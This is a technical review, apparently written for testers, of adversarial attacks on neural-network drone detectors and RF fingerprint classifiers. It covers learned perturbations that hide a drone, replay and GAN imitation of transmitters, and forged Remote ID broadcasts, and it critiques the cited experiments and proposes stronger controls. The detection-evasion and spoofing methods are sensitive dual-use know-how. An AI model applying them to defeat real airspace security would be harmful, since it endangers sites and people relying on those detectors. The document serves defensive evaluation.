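SPR = 10 · log₁₀(signal power / perturbation power)

At a drone-to-interference power ratio of 10 decibels, the added signal has a tenth of the drone's power, and at 20 decibels it has a hundredth. A lower ratio therefore means a stronger attack. Many papers use the inverse ratio, so they write 10 decibels as −10. The ratio should use the power of each signal at the receiver, since the drone and the source of the interference may be at different distances from it.

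With an SPR of 10 decibels, Sadeghi and Larsson's universal perturbation cut the classifier's accuracy by half, while noise of equal power reduced it far less. Shifting the perturbation in time hardly weakened it, so the adversary did not need to match the signal's timing. The perturbation was also about as effective when the researchers computed it on a different network from the one they attacked. This carry-over, called transfer, lets an adversary prepare an attack on a stand-in model.

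Later experiments found transfer much less reliable. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (Gopalakrishnan and Hailes, 2025) tested networks that recognise people's activities from changes in Wi-Fi signals. On one dataset, the strongest white-box attacks succeeded 69.4% of the time on average, while attacks carried over from another network succeeded 22.1% of the time. But *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 81.7% success against a fingerprint classifier with almost no knowledge of it, though the perturbation was added in software. A tester therefore cannot assume that keeping a model secret will protect it, or that an attack developed on a stand-in will work on the real model.

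### Why changes to spectrogram pixels seldom survive transmission

The easiest way to attack an image classifier is to calculate which pixels to change. For a spectrogram, the adversary then needs a radio signal that produces those pixels, and there may not be one.

One obstacle is that a typical spectrogram discards phase. *Concealed Electronic Countermeasures of Radar Signal with Adversarial Examples* (2023) explains, for radar, that an altered spectrogram therefore lacks half of what is needed to rebuild a signal. For audio, *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes keeping the phase of the original recording and putting it back afterwards. This requires having the recording, so it does not work for someone transmitting towards a receiver whose samples they never see.

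Overlapping windows also prevent an attacker from changing one column freely without affecting the next. When each window moves by half its length, every sample contributes to two neighbouring columns. *Beyond L_p clipping* (2021), also about audio, notes that this overlap makes it impossible to reconstruct a signal exactly from changed magnitudes. The usual algorithm finds an approximation, which may lose the small changes the attack depended on. The attack may also require darker pixels. Because a second transmitter can only add a signal, it could darken a pixel only by cancelling the drone's wave with one that reaches the receiver in opposite phase.

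Reflections and distance change the strength and phase of a perturbation transmitted as a radio signal. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) simulated this for a modulation classifier in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*. Attacks designed without allowing for these changes failed. Attacks designed for the path to one receiver worked there but did not fool the same kind of classifier at another receiver. When the researchers included all the paths in the calculation, they found a perturbation that fooled several receivers at once.

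Gopalakrishnan and Hailes estimated how much physical limits weaken an attack, without transmitting anything. They forced their perturbations to vary over time, frequency and antennas roughly as a real Wi-Fi channel does. At an SPR of 10 decibels, the average success of universal perturbations against activity recognition fell from 59.1% to 30.3% on one dataset and from 72.3% to 20.5% on another. These limits only approximate a real channel, but the results suggest that a purely digital test can greatly overstate the danger.

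### The 2022 transmissions

An early over-the-air demonstration concerned modulation and involved no drones. Sandler, Relich and colleagues (2022) compared universal perturbations with class-specific ones in *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications Deep Neural Networks*. A class-specific perturbation is a single signal used for all inputs of one class, so an adversary needs to know what kind of signal they want to disguise, but not the individual samples. In their tests, class-specific perturbations were more effective than fully universal ones.

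They then transmitted the signals over distances of about 1.2 to 4.9 metres. The received signal weakened by 11.8 decibels over that range, but the classifier's accuracy on perturbed signals changed by less than 1%. They tested two controls, Gaussian noise of the same size as the perturbation and a randomly shuffled copy of it, and neither reduced accuracy much. With the perturbation 14 decibels below the signal, the share of wrongly decoded bits was less than 1% higher than with equally strong noise, so a friendly receiver could still use the link.

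In another test, a separate transmitter sent the perturbation with no synchronisation, and the attack was only moderately weaker. Based on this result, Sandler and colleagues proposed in 2022 that one drone could carry the equipment to mask a whole swarm, but they tested neither a drone nor a swarm. A cable also kept the two radios' clocks in step, which removed the tuning errors that had helped the classifier in Flowers and colleagues' simulations. Later studies should use controls at least as good as those of Sandler and colleagues.

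### Hiding one drone and leaving the others visible

Gazit and colleagues attacked five object detectors. These networks draw a box around each signal they find in a spectrogram and label it with a drone type and a confidence between 0 and 1, so they can report several drones in one spectrogram. Four of the detectors were versions of YOLO, a widely used family, and the fifth was Faster R-CNN, which has a different design.

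The team recorded four DJI models separately in a shielded room: the Mavic 2 Zoom, Mavic Pro, Mavic Air and Matrice 600. They mixed the recordings in software so that several drones appeared in the same picture. They used 40% of the data to train the detectors they would attack, another 40% to train substitute detectors for the adversary to use, and the rest for testing. For the attack, they recorded the drone to be hidden in ordinary surroundings and mixed in the recordings of the other drones.

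The perturbation was learned as I/Q samples, so a radio could transmit it directly. Each step of the calculation from I/Q samples to spectrogram to detector score is smooth, so a computer can work out how a small change in any sample affects the detector's confidence. Random timing changes during training meant the finished signal did not have to line up with the drone's.

Training rewarded the perturbation for reducing the detector's confidence in boxes over the target drone, and penalised it for changing the confidence given to other types of drone. The penalty helps the adversary, because staff would notice if every drone vanished from the display at once.

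In software, the researchers scored the detectors by average precision. A detection counted as correct if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes was at least half of the area the two covered together. Average precision then summarises, over all confidence thresholds, how many signals the detector finds and how many of its boxes are right. A perfect score is 1. These are the scores for the Mavic 2 Zoom as the target, with an SPR of 10 decibels wherever the team added something:

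| Condition | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | YOLOv9 | YOLOv11 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Noise | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Perturbation from the attacked model itself (white-box) | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| From a stand-in of the same design (grey-box) | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| From stand-ins of all five designs | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
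| From stand-ins of the other four designs (black-box) | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

Noise did not impair detection, but the white-box perturbation hid the drone almost completely. It also made the other drones somewhat harder to detect. Their mean average precision was between 0.81 and 0.96, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 when nothing was added.

Knowing the detector's design helped the attacker little. Against YOLOv9 and YOLOv11, the black-box perturbation hid the drone better than one made using a stand-in model of the same design as the detector, presumably because the black-box perturbation had to work on several models during training. Keeping the choice of network secret may therefore protect a site less than its operators expect.

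However, the black-box condition was less strict than its name suggests. When the attacked detector was one version of YOLO, the stand-ins still included the three other versions. Faster R-CNN was the only attacked detector from outside the YOLO family, and it still scored 0.53 under attack. The stand-ins were also trained on recordings from the same campaign as the attacked detectors. The paper does not report whether the team kept whole recordings together when it split the data, so both sets of models could share the kind of leakage that Shulman measured. The attack might therefore transfer less well to a detector trained independently.

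The attack was also less consistent on other drones, for which the paper reports only perturbations learned on all five stand-ins. It was weak in four of the 15 combinations of drone and detector. On the Mavic Pro, YOLOv5 still scored 0.90 and Faster R-CNN 0.92, so the attack effectively failed. YOLOv8 scored 0.80 on the Matrice 600, and Faster R-CNN scored 0.80 on the Mavic Air. The attack worked best on the Matrice 600 against YOLOv11, which scored 0.03. The paper concentrates on the Mavic 2 Zoom to save space and describes the pattern as typically similar across drones, which somewhat overstates the similarity.

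The paper describes the attack's strength inconsistently. It first sets a minimum SPR of 10 decibels, but later describes adjusting the perturbation to keep the ratio below 10 decibels, which would allow a stronger attack. The later wording is probably a slip, because the results are labelled 10 decibels. The paper also says that this level keeps the interference hard to detect, but reports no attempt to detect it.

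### Three, five and seven metres

In the over-the-air test, Gazit and colleagues used one target, the Mavic 2 Zoom, and the perturbation learned on stand-ins for all five detectors. This was not a black-box test, because the adversary knew every design in use. A separate transmitter played the perturbation in a continuous loop while the drones stood at a fixed distance from the receiving antenna. The researchers made recordings with and without the perturbation, one after the other.

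They measured the missed detection rate, counting a signal as missed unless the detector drew a sufficiently accurate box with a confidence of at least 0.4. Each cell gives the percentage missed without the perturbation, then with it:

| Distance | Drones | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | YOLOv9 | YOLOv11 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | Target | 1.7 → 100 | 1.0 → 100 | 0.7 → 71.5 | 0.4 → 100 | 3.9 → 90.3 |
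| 3 m | Others | 3.6 → 6.8 | 2.8 → 2.9 | 2.3 → 3.4 | 5.2 → 5.1 | 14.7 → 6.9 |
| 5 m | Target | 0.9 → 100 | 0.2 → 100 | 5.2 → 100 | 1.7 → 100 | 2.9 → 90.7 |
| 5 m | Others | 3.3 → 6.5 | 3.6 → 5.8 | 1.7 → 12.3 | 3.9 → 16.0 | 9.4 → 3.7 |
| 7 m | Target | 3.0 → 100 | 1.3 → 99.5 | 9.6 → 100 | 3.0 → 100 | 7.6 → 87.5 |
| 7 m | Others | 2.1 → 6.7 | 11.0 → 13.6 | 1.1 → 5.7 | 12.3 → 18.3 | 11.0 → 3.3 |

The paper reports that the attack degraded detection of the other drones by at most 18.3%. That figure is YOLOv11's miss rate for those drones under attack at seven metres. The detector missed 12.3% without the attack, so the rise was six percentage points. The largest rise was 12.1 points, for the same detector at five metres. Faster R-CNN missed fewer of the other drones during the attack than before it at all three distances, by as much as 7.8 points. Changing conditions may have shifted miss rates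 by several points between recordings, in which case the smaller rises are weak evidence that the attack affected the other drones.

A change in recording conditions could hardly explain why the target disappeared. It is puzzling, though, that the same kind of perturbation worked better over the air than in software. The five detectors kept an average precision of 0.23 to 0.54 for this drone in software, but most of them found nothing over the air.

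The choice of measure may explain part of the difference. Average precision includes boxes at every confidence level, whereas the missed detection rate ignores those below 0.4. A detector that still found the drone with a confidence of 0.3 would get some credit under the first measure and none under the second. A box in slightly the wrong place also counts as a miss, although it would still raise an alarm at a real site. The paper says that precise annotations were unavailable for the transmitted recordings and does not explain what the team compared the boxes with.

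More interference may also have reached the receiver than the team intended. They adjusted the transmitter to match the level in the software test, but the paper gives no measured SPR for the transmitted signals. Strong enough interference hides a drone without any optimisation. Transmitting ordinary noise at the same received power would have shown whether power alone explained the result, but the over-the-air table includes no such control.

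Plain interference confined to the target's channel could also have hidden the target and left most of the other drones visible, because the target stayed on one predetermined channel while the other three chose their own. The noise control in software doesn't fully rule this out, because white noise spreads its power over the whole recorded band. If the drone occupied a tenth of that band, only a tenth of the noise would fall on its signal, making the signal-to-noise ratio there 20 decibels instead of 10. Even noise concentrated on the channel at 10 decibels would probably not hide a drone from a good detector, so I/Q optimisation remains the most likely explanation for the software results. For the transmitted results, the question is open until someone measures the received power and repeats the test with noise.

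A detector that misses most of a drone's signals may still find the drone during a flight. At five metres, Faster R-CNN found 9.3% of the target's signals. If detections were independent, it would have a 62% chance of finding the drone at least once in ten signals, and a 95% chance in 30. A rule requiring several detections in a row would lower those chances considerably. Where the table shows 100% of signals missed, the true detection rate could still be above zero. How far above depends on how many signals the team recorded, which the paper does not report. Missing all of 300 independent signals, for example, would be compatible with a detection rate of about 1%.

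Gazit and colleagues call their results a proof of concept and acknowledge that they worked in an office, with drones that were switched on but idle and at fixed distances. They also kept the target from changing channel, used one receiving position, reported no effect on the pilot's link and did not attack a defended model. There is strong evidence that a learned perturbation can hide a drone from known detectors in software, and reasonably good evidence that such a signal can work across a few metres of air. There is very little evidence about whether it would work for a drone approaching an airfield.

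Recent work on Wi-Fi supports the view that transmitted attacks can succeed without knowledge of the model, but may need more power. Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection*, altered a router's signals to stop a nearby device from recognising what people were doing. Their attack succeeded over the air more than 50% of the time, while 99.7% of data packets still arrived. The perturbation had about 40% of the signal's power, four times the share in the drone test. The comparison is loose because the attack changed only the known opening part of each Wi-Fi packet and targeted models that did a different job.

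### What a tester should add

The most useful addition is a better set of controls. At each position, the tester records under four conditions: nothing added, the perturbation, white noise of the same received power, and noise with the same power at each frequency as the perturbation but random phases. The last condition shows whether the learned structure matters or only the choice of channel. Sandler and colleagues' shuffled control can't show this, because shuffling samples tends to spread their power evenly over the band. Alternating the four conditions many times in random order prevents a passing Wi-Fi user from affecting only one of them.

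Testers need the recording with nothing added at every distance, not just one, because a high missed detection rate at 500 metres might come from either the perturbation or the radio path. In a simulation of a different radio task, *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* (2026) separates errors due to the perturbation from errors that the radio path had already caused. It also found that a poor path can weaken the perturbation.

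Range could favour the defender or the adversary. If the interference travels with the drone, both signals fade together and their ratio stays roughly constant, but both sink towards the receiver's noise. In decibels, the perturbation's strength relative to that noise is:

perturbation-to-noise ratio = signal-to-noise ratio − SPR

If the interference travels with the drone at an SPR of 10 decibels, a drone signal received 20 decibels above the noise comes with a perturbation 10 decibels above the noise. When the drone is so far away that its signal only equals the noise, the perturbation is 10 decibels below the noise. Sandler and colleagues found in simulation that adding enough noise after the perturbation made both universal and class-specific attacks ineffective. A detector that works on very weak signals might therefore find a distant drone despite the interference and lose it as it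 approaches. If the interference comes from a fixed transmitter instead, the SPR changes throughout the flight. Testers should record the received SPR at each distance rather than infer it from the transmitter's setting.

Tests of motion and channel hopping can start in software, using existing recordings. Zheng and colleagues' published dataset includes several flight states, frequency hopping, Wi-Fi interference and recordings from different days. *Cognitive Fusion of ZC Sequences and Time-Frequency Images for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes other collections recorded in flight over changing distances, including one with and without a clear line of sight. Adding the perturbation unchanged to these recordings would make the attack easier than it is in practice, because the drone's signal has crossed the air and the perturbation has not. The tester should pass the perturbation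 through a separate simulated path with changing delay, strength and phase, then confirm the most worrying cases by real transmission in a shielded facility or on an authorised range.

During those transmissions, the drone should fly, turn and change channels as it normally would, and receivers in at least two places should record it. Simulations by Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues suggest that a perturbation that defeats one receiver may fail at another. The tester should also log the pilot's link, which the attack must preserve under the threat model. Results should include the number of separate signals and flights, the missed detection rate at the threshold fixed during the baseline test, and the time until the first alarm on each approach. The tester should keep low-confidence detections too, because if the drone regularly scores just below the threshold, a better decision rule might still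 detect it.

Finally, the tester should include a defended model. Gazit and colleagues suggest training on perturbed examples and looking for abnormal signals, but they tested neither. Replaying the old perturbation to a defended detector is a weak test because that perturbation was designed for the undefended model. The tester should compute a new perturbation against the defended detector, with the defence included in the calculation, and repeat the same controls.

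## Testing against imitated radio signals

An imitated signal has to pass for a particular drone model or individual aircraft, whereas hiding a drone means making its real signal look like background. Ma and colleagues used RF fingerprints to measure how much harder it is to make a classifier give one chosen label than any wrong label. Their network correctly identified 97.6% of signals from ten small transmitters. A perturbation with a thousandth of the signal's power, designed to cause any error, cut this to 5.2%. When a perturbation of the same power was designed to make every signal pass for one chosen device, only 21.3% of signals received that label.

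An imitated signal can copy features that all drones of a model share, such as the frequency-hopping pattern and video bandwidth, but still lack the RF fingerprint of the specific drone being imitated. Forged Remote ID messages need a separate test.

### From an unrelated signal to a learned one

It makes sense to try imitations in order of the effort they take. The easiest is an unrelated signal with roughly the right power and bandwidth. It serves as a control, because a classifier that accepts it will accept almost anything. The second is a replayed recording of the genuine transmitter, and the third is a learned imitation, which a model generates to resemble the genuine signal.

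*Injecting Reliable Radio Frequency Fingerprints Using Metasurface for The Internet of Things* (2020) distinguishes signal replay, where the attacker resends a recording unchanged, from feature replay, where the attacker adjusts a signal until it resembles the original on arrival. Learned imitation is a way to automate feature replay.

An unchanged recording doesn't arrive looking like the original, because it has crossed the air twice and passed through the adversary's equipment in between. Shi, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Network for Wireless Signal Spoofing*, write this out for phase, the point in its cycle that a wave has reached. Apart from the part that encodes the data, a genuine signal reaches the defender with the phase

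θ_T + θ_TR

where θ_T comes from the transmitter's hardware and θ_TR from the path to the receiver. A replay arrives with

θ_T + θ_TA + θ_A + θ_AR

The added terms come from the path to the adversary, the adversary's own hardware, and the path from the adversary to the defender. The sum still contains the genuine device's shift, but it also contains the replaying radio's. The same is true of other hardware flaws. Albousayri and Hamdaoui (2026), in *Replicating the Signature*, note that earlier replay studies found that this limited how well a replay could pass for the original device.

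### Learning from a second receiver

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into signals. The discriminator receives a mixture of genuine and generated signals and estimates the probability D that each is genuine. In the standard form, the discriminator tries to raise the following quantity and the generator tries to lower it:

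E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a genuine signal, z is a set of random numbers, G(z) is the signal generated from them, and E means the average. The discriminator raises the total by scoring genuine signals near 1 and generated ones near 0. The generator affects only the second term, which it lowers by producing signals that score higher. Each time the generator improves, the discriminator must rely on another difference between genuine and generated signals. If the training succeeds completely, D is ½ for every signal, and the discriminator does no better than guessing.

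Shi and colleagues split the generator and discriminator between two simulated radios. The adversary's transmitter ran the generator, and a second receiver, placed very close to the defender's, ran the discriminator and sent its results back. The discriminator scored the signals after they had passed through a simulated channel, so the generator learned to correct for the channel and the transmitter's hardware without anyone measuring either. The defender's separate network, already trained to tell one transmitter from others, accepted 7.9% of unrelated signals as genuine, 36.2% of replays and 76.2% of GAN imitations.

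A year later Shi, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2020), in *Generative Adversarial Network in the Air*, added more antennas. Each cell gives the percentage of false signals the defender accepted:

| Imitation | One antenna each | Four at the defender's receiver only | Four at the adversary's transmitter only | Four each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated signal | 7.9 | 6.3 | not reported | 12.4 |
| Replay | 36.2 | 33.2 | 45.8 | 69.8 |
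| GAN | 76.2 | 62.0 | 100 | 80.8 |

The ranking is the same in every test, but the GAN's lead over replay shrinks from 40 points to 11 when every radio has four antennas. A tester who skipped replay because it is the weaker attack could miss a serious problem.

Neither paper involved drones. Both used generic transmitters sending a few bits in a simple modulation, and the researchers also simulated the radio channel, despite the second paper's title. Their hardware test measured only how fast the networks ran. They represented the whole hardware fingerprint with a single phase shift per antenna, so much of what the defender's network recognised must have been the signal's path, which depends on where the transmitter stood. Moving the adversary by a tenth of the distance between the genuine transmitter and the defender, without retraining, cut the GAN's success from 76.2% to 65.2%. The defender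 had also never trained on replays or generated signals, so all of these rates measure success against an unprepared classifier.

### Twelve Bluetooth devices, then thirty-one

*Stay Connected, Leave no Trace* (2020) tested over-the-air impersonation against a published method of fingerprinting Wi-Fi devices in an office building, sending 1,000 packets from each of several places. Impersonation was possible even from behind a 30-centimetre reinforced concrete wall.

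Later work tried to remove the adversary's need to be near the defender. *Collusion-Driven Impersonation Attack on Channel-Resistant RF Fingerprinting* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) places the helping receiver elsewhere and gives it the defender's classifier and fingerprint-extraction method. That method subtracts the average of a signal's logarithmic spectrum from the whole spectrum to remove the effect of the path, though it does so completely only if the path weakens all frequencies equally. Defenders want such features so that they can recognise a device anywhere, but the same property lets a receiver elsewhere check an imitation for the adversary. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time, but it was tested only in simulation.

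Albousayri and Hamdaoui rebuilt this attack for recorded Bluetooth signals. It worked very well when the adversary had the defender's classifier but failed otherwise. Their own attack needs no feedback from the defender. It estimates eight hardware flaws from a captured signal, such as a small frequency error or a mismatch between I and Q, then builds a new signal with those flaws and any message the adversary chooses. Being able to choose the message makes this attack more dangerous than replay, which can only repeat an old one.

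Against a classifier trained to recognise 12 devices, more than 97% of the imitations were classified as the intended device, although the adversary had access to neither the classifier nor the receiver. With 31 devices, success fell to between 39.6% and 50.3%, depending on the version of the attack, compared with 3.2% for guessing. When there are more devices, more of them have similar flaws, so it is harder to imitate one without matching another. Albousayri and Hamdaoui add that an adversary could easily pass for *any* of the 31. This is little evidence of a good imitation, because their classifier assigns every input to a known device, even random noise.

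These rates come from feeding the samples straight into the classifier. Albousayri and Hamdaoui also transmitted their imitations over 1.5 and 7 metres, once with a metal reflector blocking the direct path, but the 97% does not cover those transmissions.

The attack did worst against a classifier whose input was the change in phase from one sample to the next. That classifier was also the most accurate when the location or channel changed, so in this case the defender did not have to trade accuracy for resistance to the attack.

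### Making one device pass for another

An adversary can also perturb a real transmitter's signal until a fingerprint classifier mistakes that transmitter for another. Ma and colleagues (December 2025) tested this on 20 LoRa devices, small radios that send sensor readings over long distances at low power. They recorded the devices from two metres away in an office over five months, and trained three network designs on ten devices at a time. The table gives the SPR of each perturbation; a lower SPR means a stronger perturbation.

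| What the adversary had | Perturbation | Goal | SPR | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network and its training data | A new one for each signal | Any wrong device | 54 dB | 96.2% |
| The network and its training data | A new one for each signal | One chosen device | 5 dB | 98.9% |
| Separate recordings of the same devices, and a simplified network | One for all signals | Any wrong device | 30 dB | 88.2% |
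| Other devices using the same protocol, and another design of network | One for all signals, starting late | Any wrong device | 18 dB | 81.7% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the strengths differ and the 88.2% is for a different network design from the rest. The strengths also need some caution, because the first row's attack reached 96.2% at 54 decibels but, judging by the confusion matrix, 94.8% with a perturbation about 250 times as powerful. The last figure is 81.7% in the abstract and 80.5% in the conclusion. Either way, the attack was far more effective than plain noise of equal strength, which caused errors in about 0.4% of cases.

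The last row is the most realistic, but its test counted any wrong label as a success, so it does not measure how often impersonation succeeds. Ma and colleagues found that as a universal perturbation gets stronger, the network labels almost every signal as one particular device, which the adversary did not choose. Success levels off at 90% because a tenth of the signals do come from that device. Ma and colleagues suggest that such an attack could impersonate any device without knowledge of the network, but only the white-box test aimed at a chosen one.

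The researchers added the perturbation to the finished spectrogram, after the receiver had corrected the frequency and reduced the effects of the path, and never transmitted it. They also calculated the effect of a late start, which allowed for the time an adversary needs to detect a packet, rather than testing it over the air. An SPR inside a processed spectrogram is not a ratio of radio powers, so these numbers are not comparable with the 10 decibels of the over-the-air attack that hid a drone.

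### Catching the impostor

Verification applies open-set recognition to fingerprints, so that the system can reject an impostor. Two recent papers report good results for it.

Dhakal, Shekhar and Niure Kandel (2025), in *Adversarial-Resilient RF Fingerprinting*, used ten software-defined radios of the same model. They treated seven as genuine and two as rogue, and used the tenth to set the detection threshold. Their convolutional network gives a probability for each of the seven genuine radios and reports a rogue if the highest probability is below the threshold. To simulate an adversary imitating the genuine radios, they trained a GAN on the genuine signals and added 1,000 of its outputs to the test. The detector accepted 97.6% of genuine samples and caught 96.7% of rogue ones.

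The 96.7% detection rate combines the 1,000 generated samples with 3,984 from the two real rogue radios. The detector missed about 164 of these, and the paper does not report how many of those were generated. If all of them were, the detector caught only about 84% of the imitations.

The imitations may also have been easy to catch. The researchers trained the GAN against its own discriminator, not against the detector. They trained it on all seven genuine radios together, so its signals may have resembled a mixture of radios rather than any single one, and a detector that requires one confident match would tend to reject a mixture. They did not transmit the generated samples, test replayed signals or move the radios. They also took the training and test samples of the genuine radios from the same collection, which could have allowed the recording leakage that Shulman measured.

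Movement is the problem that Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-channel Specific Emitter Identification and Verification via Signal Envelope*, set out to solve. A flying drone's signal may arrive mostly by a direct path at one moment and mostly by reflections at the next, and this changes the apparent fingerprint. Their network uses the fluctuation in the signal's strength as a clue to the state of the path and corrects the fingerprint accordingly. It then measures how far the result f lies from the stored average μ of each known device:

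d = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

The matrix Σ describes how that device's fingerprint normally varies, so a deviation counts for more in directions where the fingerprint rarely varies. The system rejects a signal if its fingerprint is too far from even the nearest device's. Training the system requires no examples of attacks.

Chen and colleagues tested their system entirely in simulation, with four known drones and one unknown. In the hardest conditions, reflections carried ten times as much power as the direct signal. The system then detected 96.1% of the unknown drone's signals when the signal had ten times the power of the noise, and 70.5% when the two were equal.

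In the test that produced the 96.1% detection rate, the system also rejected 940 of the 8,000 genuine signals, or almost 12%, although the designers had set the threshold to reject 5%. With the threshold adjusted to reject exactly 5%, detection fell to 92.1%. At a real site, these false rejections would mean flagging the site's own drones as impostors.

The unknown drone was also easy to tell apart from the known ones. Its gain mismatch between I and Q was 5%, compared with at most about 1% for the known drones, and another flaw, a stray tone, was more than twice as strong as in any of them. The system was not tested against a replay or a learned imitation, so the result shows only that it can notice unfamiliar hardware through a changing path. The Bluetooth results give some reason to doubt that it could notice a careful copy.

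### What probably carries over to drones

None of these experiments tested a drone classifier against an imitation of a whole drone link, including its frequency-hopping commands, telemetry and video, and no other public test appears to have done so. Conclusions about drones are therefore inferences from tests on other radios.

Replay would probably fool a classifier of drone types much more often than the 36.2% in the 2019 simulation, so a learned imitation may be unnecessary. The defender in that simulation was looking for one transmitter at one place, and a replayed signal doesn't quite match either. A classifier of types learns to ignore such differences because it must recognise every unit of a model wherever it flies, and replay leaves the pattern of hops and the shape of the video band largely intact. Upadhyay and colleagues found that a detector can be fooled even without imitation,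 when a controller with no aircraft caused false reports in half the scans.

Learned imitation matters most for verifying an individual drone. Movement could make imitation harder, because the adversary's signal has to match a fingerprint through a changing path, but it also forces the defender to tolerate more variation. It's unclear which effect is larger.

A tester can settle much of this with equipment that most radio laboratories own. In a shielded room, a separate radio replays recordings of each drone model and its controller, and the tester counts how often the classifier reports that model. The test needs two controls. The first is an unrelated signal from the same radio, to check whether the classifier reports a drone whenever something transmits. The second is the genuine drone transmitting from the replaying radio's position. If a fingerprint verifier rejects the genuine drone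 there too, it has learned the position, and its rejection of replays is weak evidence that it can recognise the drone's transmitter.

Anyone who trains a classifier to reject replays should test it with a replaying radio that was not used in training, because the classifier may have learned only the flaws of the training radio. Testers who use a learned imitation should train it against the detector under test, including its rejection rule, which Dhakal and colleagues did not do with their GAN. With every result, testers should report how many genuine signals the system rejected at the same threshold.

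## Checking whether a broadcast identity and position are true

An adversary can impersonate a particular drone in a Remote ID message just by entering its serial number, which is easier than copying the small hardware flaws behind its RF fingerprint. The message states the drone's identity and position, but decoding it correctly tells a receiver only what the sender claims.

### What the two broadcasts declare

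US rules require a drone to broadcast a serial number or temporary session ID, the position and altitude of both the drone and its control station, the drone's velocity, the time of the measurement and any emergency (Webb, Bjorkman and colleagues, 2026, *Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*). Under the usual technical standard, the drone sends this at least once a second over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. The drone gets its position from its own satellite navigation. Nothing in the message ties that position to the place the signal came from (Dickerson, Guvenc and colleagues, 2026, *RSS-Based Verification of Drone Remote ID Position Claims with Unknown Transmit Power*).

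DJI built DroneID into its drones before the US rule existed. It also gives the positions of the drone and its pilot, but over DJI's own radio link. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and the CISPA security institute published the first description of it in 2023, which is summarised in Ruhr University Bochum's *Security Vulnerabilities Detected in Drones Made by DJI*. The data were unencrypted, so practically anyone could read them. The team also found 16 vulnerabilities across four models, some of which let an attacker change a drone's serial number. Ruhr University Bochum (2023) later corrected its announcement to say that DJI had already fixed the vulnerabilities.

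Those fixes protect the drone's software, but they don't help a receiver check whether a message from some other transmitter is true. *Not the Drones You're Looking For*, a 2024 talk at the No Hat security conference, presented practical attacks on receivers for DroneID and for Open Drone ID, an open implementation of the standard behind the US and European rules. For both systems, the attacks forged drones and operators, falsified identities and positions, or stopped the receiver from identifying real drones.

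Regulators deliberately made both systems open so that any police officer or nearby pilot could read the broadcast at once, without exchanging keys first. *TBRD* (Veara, Moy and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a trade-off between openness and security that crewed aviation's position broadcasts share. The technical standard makes authentication, or proof of who sent a message, optional. The drone can add a digital signature, but an observer needs a constant internet connection to check it.

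This openness lets a forger put a phantom drone on the display using a transmitter and no aircraft. A real drone over a power station can broadcast a false position outside the no-fly zone. Veara and colleagues describe a smuggler who flies a drone into a prison while broadcasting a cloned identity, so that the drone appears to comply with the rules. They also describe someone who records a legitimate drone's messages and replays them near a stadium, which could lead the police to investigate an innocent operator.

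False messages can also damage an RF classifier that never decodes them. Suppose a site collects its own training recordings and, to save work, labels each clip with the drone type given in the accompanying broadcast. The site would then label background as a drone when the broadcast describes a phantom, and label one model as another when the broadcast gives a false type. A classifier trained on these labels would keep the errors after the forger has left. Testing it on whole held-out recordings would not reveal the errors, because the test labels would be wrong in the same way. The safest labels come from flights that the site arranged itself.

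### Proving who sent a message

With a digital signature, the drone signs each message with a private key and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Veara and colleagues considered this too demanding for the small processors in many Remote ID transmitters. Their system, TBRD, uses TESLA, an existing protocol that Europe's Galileo navigation satellites also use. TESLA relies on a hash function H, which turns any input into a short value and which nobody can feasibly run backwards. It works as follows:

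1. Before the flight, a protected part of the pilot's phone picks a random key and hashes it repeatedly, producing roughly one key for each second of the planned flight. Each key is the hash of the one made before it, K₍ᵢ₋₁₎ = H(Kᵢ), and the last one made is K₀.
2. The phone sends K₀ to a trusted server, along with the identities of the drone and operator, and loads the keys for the flight onto the drone.
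3. In second i, the drone uses Kᵢ to compute an authentication code, a short value that depends on both the key and the message. It broadcasts the message, the code and the previous second's key, K₍ᵢ₋₁₎.
4. The receiver stores the message, because it cannot check the code yet. A second later the drone releases Kᵢ, and the receiver recomputes the code and compares the two.
5. The receiver hashes Kᵢ a total of i times and checks that the result equals the K₀ on the server.
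6. It also compares the arrival time with the start of the flight, to confirm that Kᵢ was still secret when the message arrived.

For the message sent in the third second, the receiver waits for K₃, which arrives in the fourth, and hashes it three times to reach K₀. (The paper's example has four hashes, apparently by mistake.) Anyone who hears K₃ can work out K₂ and K₁, but not K₄, so they can't forge the next message. Lost messages are also less of a problem, because a receiver that misses K₃ can compute it from K₄.

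The added data take 68 bytes: four for a counter, 32 for the code and 32 for the released key. Veara and colleagues found that computing each code took 10 milliseconds on a microcontroller that many Remote ID transmitters use. A digital signature took 139 bytes and 1.2 seconds, which is too slow to sign a message every second. Multiplying the time by the power the chip drew gives about 1.3 millijoules for the code and 260 for the signature.

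This comparison favours TBRD because the researchers chose an unusually strong signature to match the strength of their code. A signature on a standard 256-bit curve, which most secure websites rely on, is 64 bytes long and needs much less computation. TBRD's code could also be shortened, as Galileo's codes are to 40 bits, but a fair comparison would probably show a smaller saving.

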